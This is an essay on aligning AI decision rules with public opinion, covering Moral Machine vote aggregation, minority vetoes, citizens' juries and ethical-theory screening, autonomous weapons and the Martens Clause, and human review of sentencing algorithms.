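Noothigattu and colleagues intended this as a last resort, for dilemmas that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle. They proved that, under their model of people's preferences, the choice of voting method hardly matters, because the common methods all accept the highest-scoring outcome.

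The rule picked the same outcome as a slower simulated vote 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures show that averaging loses little information, but not that the choices are right or even that they match what the visitors would have chosen. The program had only about 14 answers per person, and even with 30 per person, a separate simulation found the correct winner only 84 per cent of the time.

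Combining the judgments of a million people tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not a prejudice that most of them share. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should affect who dies.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging also gives a minority less than its share of influence. Suppose a quarter of the population has one set of weights and everyone else has another. The table applies their model to the cases where the two groups disagree.

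| How often the groups disagree | Share of disputes the 25% minority wins |
|---|---|
| 50% of choices | 20% |
| 67% of choices | 16% |
| 83% of choices | 9% |

The minority loses most when its views are furthest from the majority's, and the majority can increase that loss by exaggerating its own views. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever such tactics settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every dispute.

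A majority vote on each dilemma would be no better for the minority, which would always lose. A lottery could give the minority a proportional say by having the car follow the moral weights of one randomly chosen person in each emergency. Nobody would gain by lying about their preferences, but two identical crashes could end differently by chance, which a victim's family would not accept as a reason.

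### Approving of a rule but not buying the car

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) found that many people have two preferences, which is a problem for voting because it assumes each person has only one. In the first of six online studies, 76 per cent of 182 Americans thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

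Few people wanted to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers.

Economists and psychologists call this a social dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each buyer is better off with a car that puts its passengers first. Governments often solve such problems with regulation, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. Respondents disliked that solution too. Their median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths. If such a rule put off enough buyers, more people could die from the delay in adopting safer cars than the rule would save.

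A developer who wants to follow the public must therefore choose between what people endorse as citizens and what they want as customers. People's moral judgements seem the better guide for choosing the rule, because self-interest influences them less. Purchase intentions still matter, because even a good rule can't save lives if people refuse to ride in the cars.

These answers date from 2015, and the researchers cautioned that public sentiment might change. Driverless taxis may also weaken the dilemma, because a passenger who hails one doesn't choose its software.

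### Legitimacy, respect and evidence

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that governments should consider public preferences without simply copying them into policy. In a democracy, they say, public support counts in a policy's favour but isn't essential, because an elected parliament can legitimately pass an unpopular law. The law's legitimacy comes from a process in which the public takes part, and answering dilemmas on a website is a poor substitute for that. Legitimacy is therefore a better reason for letting people debate and challenge a machine's rules than for making those rules match the average answer in a survey.

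Respect for the people a decision affects can be a reason to depart from the average public view. Benefit claimants have more at stake than most members of the public, who may wrongly assume that claimants share their views, as happened in the welfare experiments.

Developers could ask the affected people directly. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen volunteers, employees and representatives of donors and recipients compared possible deliveries, many answering up to 100 questions. Models built from their answers predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. Asking people works less well when they know little about the system. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest giving them interactive simulations, so they can see how an algorithm would treat them before they give an opinion.

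Public intuitions may also be evidence of what is right. The philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine research "useless" and would rely on moral theory instead. Savulescu and colleagues reply that moral theories conflict and rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who are also susceptible to framing effects. If philosophers' intuitions count as evidence, other people's arguably should too, especially when very different cultures agree.

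Agreement is weaker evidence if everyone shares the same bias. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that our intuitions about particular cases probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped groups survive. People once widely agreed that women were inferior, so a consensus can be badly wrong. Singer's argument is persuasive against intuitions with a known bad source, such as favouring one's own ethnic group, but less so against the wish to save more lives, which people can defend for reasons unrelated to its origin.

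### The Martens Clause and the public conscience

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have cited the Martens Clause, which appeals to the public conscience. The clause is a rare case in which public morality may have legal force. In 2016, Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about whether surveys support the campaigners' argument.

Carpenter wrote in Duck of Minerva that public conscience differs from public opinion. Conscience concerns what people think is right, while a poll also records what they would tolerate for practical reasons. People who support autonomous weapons after reading that the weapons protect American troops may not have changed their moral view.

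Carpenter compared this with torture, which more Americans support when a survey describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture works. Even then, a majority opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency. Carpenter therefore preferred to ask a neutral question and study people's reasons. In the 2013 survey, opponents gave moral reasons more often than supporters did.

Horowitz replied that nearly every question influences the answer, and that many people have no settled view of autonomous weapons until somebody asks. They then form opinions in response to how politicians and campaigners present the issue. Claims that a weapon does or doesn't violate the world's conscience should therefore require strong evidence.

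Carpenter is right that opinion can shift while conscience stays the same, but new facts can also change which option a person believes is morally right. In the later drone experiment, most respondents chose the autonomous drone when it was safer for civilians. Carpenter accepts that protecting civilians is a moral reason, so these respondents were arguably following their consciences.

On this evidence, the public conscience would support a ban on autonomous weapons that endanger more civilians than human pilots do, but probably not a ban on safer ones. That conclusion is tentative. In a comment on Horowitz's reply, Carpenter agreed that polls measure conscience only crudely and wanted data from outside the United States. Lawyers may also decide that the clause doesn't refer to surveys.

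### Errors, framing and prejudice

Some intuitions depend on false beliefs. Many Americans overestimated how often drones hit civilians, and a rule based on their guesses would be poor. Researchers can give people the facts and ask again, although some won't believe the figures. A developer could also write the factual condition into the rule, for example by leaving the choice to a pilot unless tests show that the software hits fewer civilians. The rule would reflect the public's reason for wanting a pilot without depending on people's estimates of the risk.

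Framing is harder to deal with. For example, a developer who asks how much a right of appeal matters to the public will get a different answer from people comparing two systems than from people judging one. Researchers can find out which intuitions persist when the framing changes, and these deserve more trust than small effects from a single questionnaire. The preference for a human decision-maker appears whether people judge one option or two, and the Moral Machine's three clusters of countries appeared even among visitors who used only the pictures.

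Prejudice can persist however a question is worded. The Moral Machine didn't ask about ethnicity or nationality, but Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller studies in which many people favoured compatriots over foreigners and some discriminated by race or disability. Anti-discrimination law can remove discriminatory options before anyone votes. This protects minorities from the majority, but it also means the vote can't be the ultimate source of the rules, because something else has to determine what goes on the ballot.

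Even an informed, stable and unprejudiced opinion may be wrong, so a developer needs a further premise to get from "most people would spare the child" to "the car should spare the child". One possible premise is that such opinions are good evidence of what is right, which Singer denies. Another is that people are entitled to set the rules they live under, which may be true even if their intuitions are unreliable. This entitlement plausibly covers how cautiously cars should drive through a town, but it is much harder to argue that it lets a majority decide whose life counts for less.

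### Checking intuitions against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to keep some public intuitions and discard others, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. They adapted it from a method of the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgements:

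1. Researchers screen the survey data. They look for answers that depend on wording or mood, come from an unrepresentative group, or conflict with how people behave.
2. Where possible, citizens' juries discuss the issue and clarify what people mean.
3. Policymakers, ethicists, other experts and members of the public compare the remaining intuitions with the main ethical theories.
4. They drop intuitions that most reasonable theories reject, however popular, and give weight to those that fit several theories. The resulting policy then goes through the normal democratic process.

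Savulescu and colleagues tried this on three Moral Machine preferences and a fourth, about disability, from other research. They used three ethical theories. Kantian ethics, as they describe it, forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. Utilitarianism aims for the greatest total well-being. Contractualism asks which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash.

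| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Rejects, on a strict reading | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Spare women over men | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Dropped |
| Spare the young | Rejects | Supports | Probably supports if the age gap is large | More deliberation |
| Spare non-disabled people | Rejects | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disability | More research |

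The method gives its clearest answers when moral theories agree, but that is also when it is least needed. All three theories reject sparing women over men, for example, so theory alone would have removed that preference. When theories conflict, Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set procedure, and public opinion may decide the outcome. They set aside the strict Kantian view on numbers of lives partly because almost nobody shares it. In one study, only 2 of 109 people would toss a coin to decide whether to save one life or five. The organisers also choose which theories count as reasonable, and a different list could produce a different policy.

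Bonnefon and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour in their review. If experts agree and the public is divided, policymakers should probably follow the experts and explain why. If experts reasonably disagree but the public is united, the public's view may decide the matter, provided it holds up across different methods and doesn't reflect prejudice. Bonnefon and colleagues do not say what should happen when both groups are divided, which is probably common.

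Discussion can improve the opinions that go into such a process, as it did when participants in the British workshops came to understand the proposed driving standard. Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare collective reflective equilibrium with referendums in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, and object that a referendum often gives a coarse result that misses the reasoning behind people's votes. A workshop captures more of that reasoning, but a few dozen participants can't represent a whole country, and whoever briefs them can influence what they conclude.

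### Letting a minority block an option

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, treat the problem as one of collective consent. Their methods remove the options that society shouldn't accept rather than picking the best one, so several or none may remain. Each person ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it burdens a minority disproportionately, or because a clearly better option exists.

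The method they find most attractive for balancing majority and minority interests is the "approval-weighted veto core", which lets a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable. The group's power is its size divided by the number of people who accept the option. The group can block the option if this power exceeds 1 minus the share of all options that every member prefers to that option.

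Suppose 100 people consider ten ways to divide sentencing between judges and software. Eighty accept full automation. The other 20 find it unacceptable and rank it last, so they prefer nine of the ten options to it. Their power is their number divided by the number of other people, or 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. To block full automation, they need power greater than 1 minus the share of options they all prefer to it, or 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so they can block it. If they all preferred only seven options to full automation, they would need more than 0.3 and would fail. When more than half of the people reject an option, their power is above 1 and they can always block it.

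Dong and colleagues compared several methods on real and simulated data, including 319 cases in which people had ranked AI-written responses to ethical questions. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority rule accepted at least one response that a minority should have been able to block under the basic version of the veto. The same happened in 37 of 60 tests based on a survey about allocating kidneys, but in none of the 60 based on the Moral Machine. The Moral Machine result is weak evidence about consent, because users reported which outcome they preferred, not which policies they found acceptable, and the researchers had to generate the answers about acceptability themselves.

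A minority's veto also depends on who writes the list of options. If someone adds five absurd sentencing schemes that everyone ranks below full automation, the 20 opponents prefer only 9 of the 15 options to full automation. They would now need a power of more than 0.4 to block it, so they lose their veto although nobody has changed their mind. The method also protects any cohesive minority, including one that objects out of prejudice, so it can't replace a check on people's reasons.

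### A judge's final say

Savulescu and colleagues' method can also be applied to a rule about handing decisions back to humans, such as one based on the intuition that a judge should make the final decision about a prison sentence.

The intuition that judges are fairer than algorithms does fairly well at the screening stage, because the fairness gap has appeared in several experiments. Better evidence of an algorithm's accuracy might narrow that gap, though. A citizens' jury on sentencing would need to find out why a judge's review reassured Black liberals less than other participants.

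The three theories support the intuition for different reasons. A Kantian could argue that a court owes a prisoner reasons from someone who has considered the case and can answer for the decision. A contractualist who might turn out to be the defendant, or the victim of a later crime, would want a reviewer who catches recommendations that are too harsh or too lenient. A utilitarian's support would depend on whether judges improve on the recommendations they overrule.

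None of these reasons supports a judge who signs whatever the program recommends. Yet in the experiments, minimal scrutiny was enough to make the procedure seem fair. Alignment targets should therefore follow this intuition only in a stricter form than the public seems to require. The judge needs enough time and information to disagree with the program, and the defendant needs a way to challenge the result. A court could check whether its judges meet this standard by recording how often they depart from the recommendation and how often a higher court overturns their decisions.

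Developers have their own reasons for wanting human control. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes advanced AI that works within limits and keeps humanity in control, rather than operating with a high degree of autonomy. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. According to THE Journal, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models with the same priorities in September 2026. Under the draft, a model must let people shut it down and must leave a task unfinished if it can't complete it within the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

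Such rules keep a person above the machine, as the public prefers, but that person is mainly whoever runs the system. Survey respondents wanted a judge, doctor or official to be involved in the individual decision. A shutdown rule does little for a defendant if the court can switch off the sentencing program but the judge never questions its recommendations.

A developer could help make that involvement real by having the program show its recommendation only after the judge has recorded a provisional sentence. A similar sequence seemed to reassure respondents in the German eye-clinic experiment.
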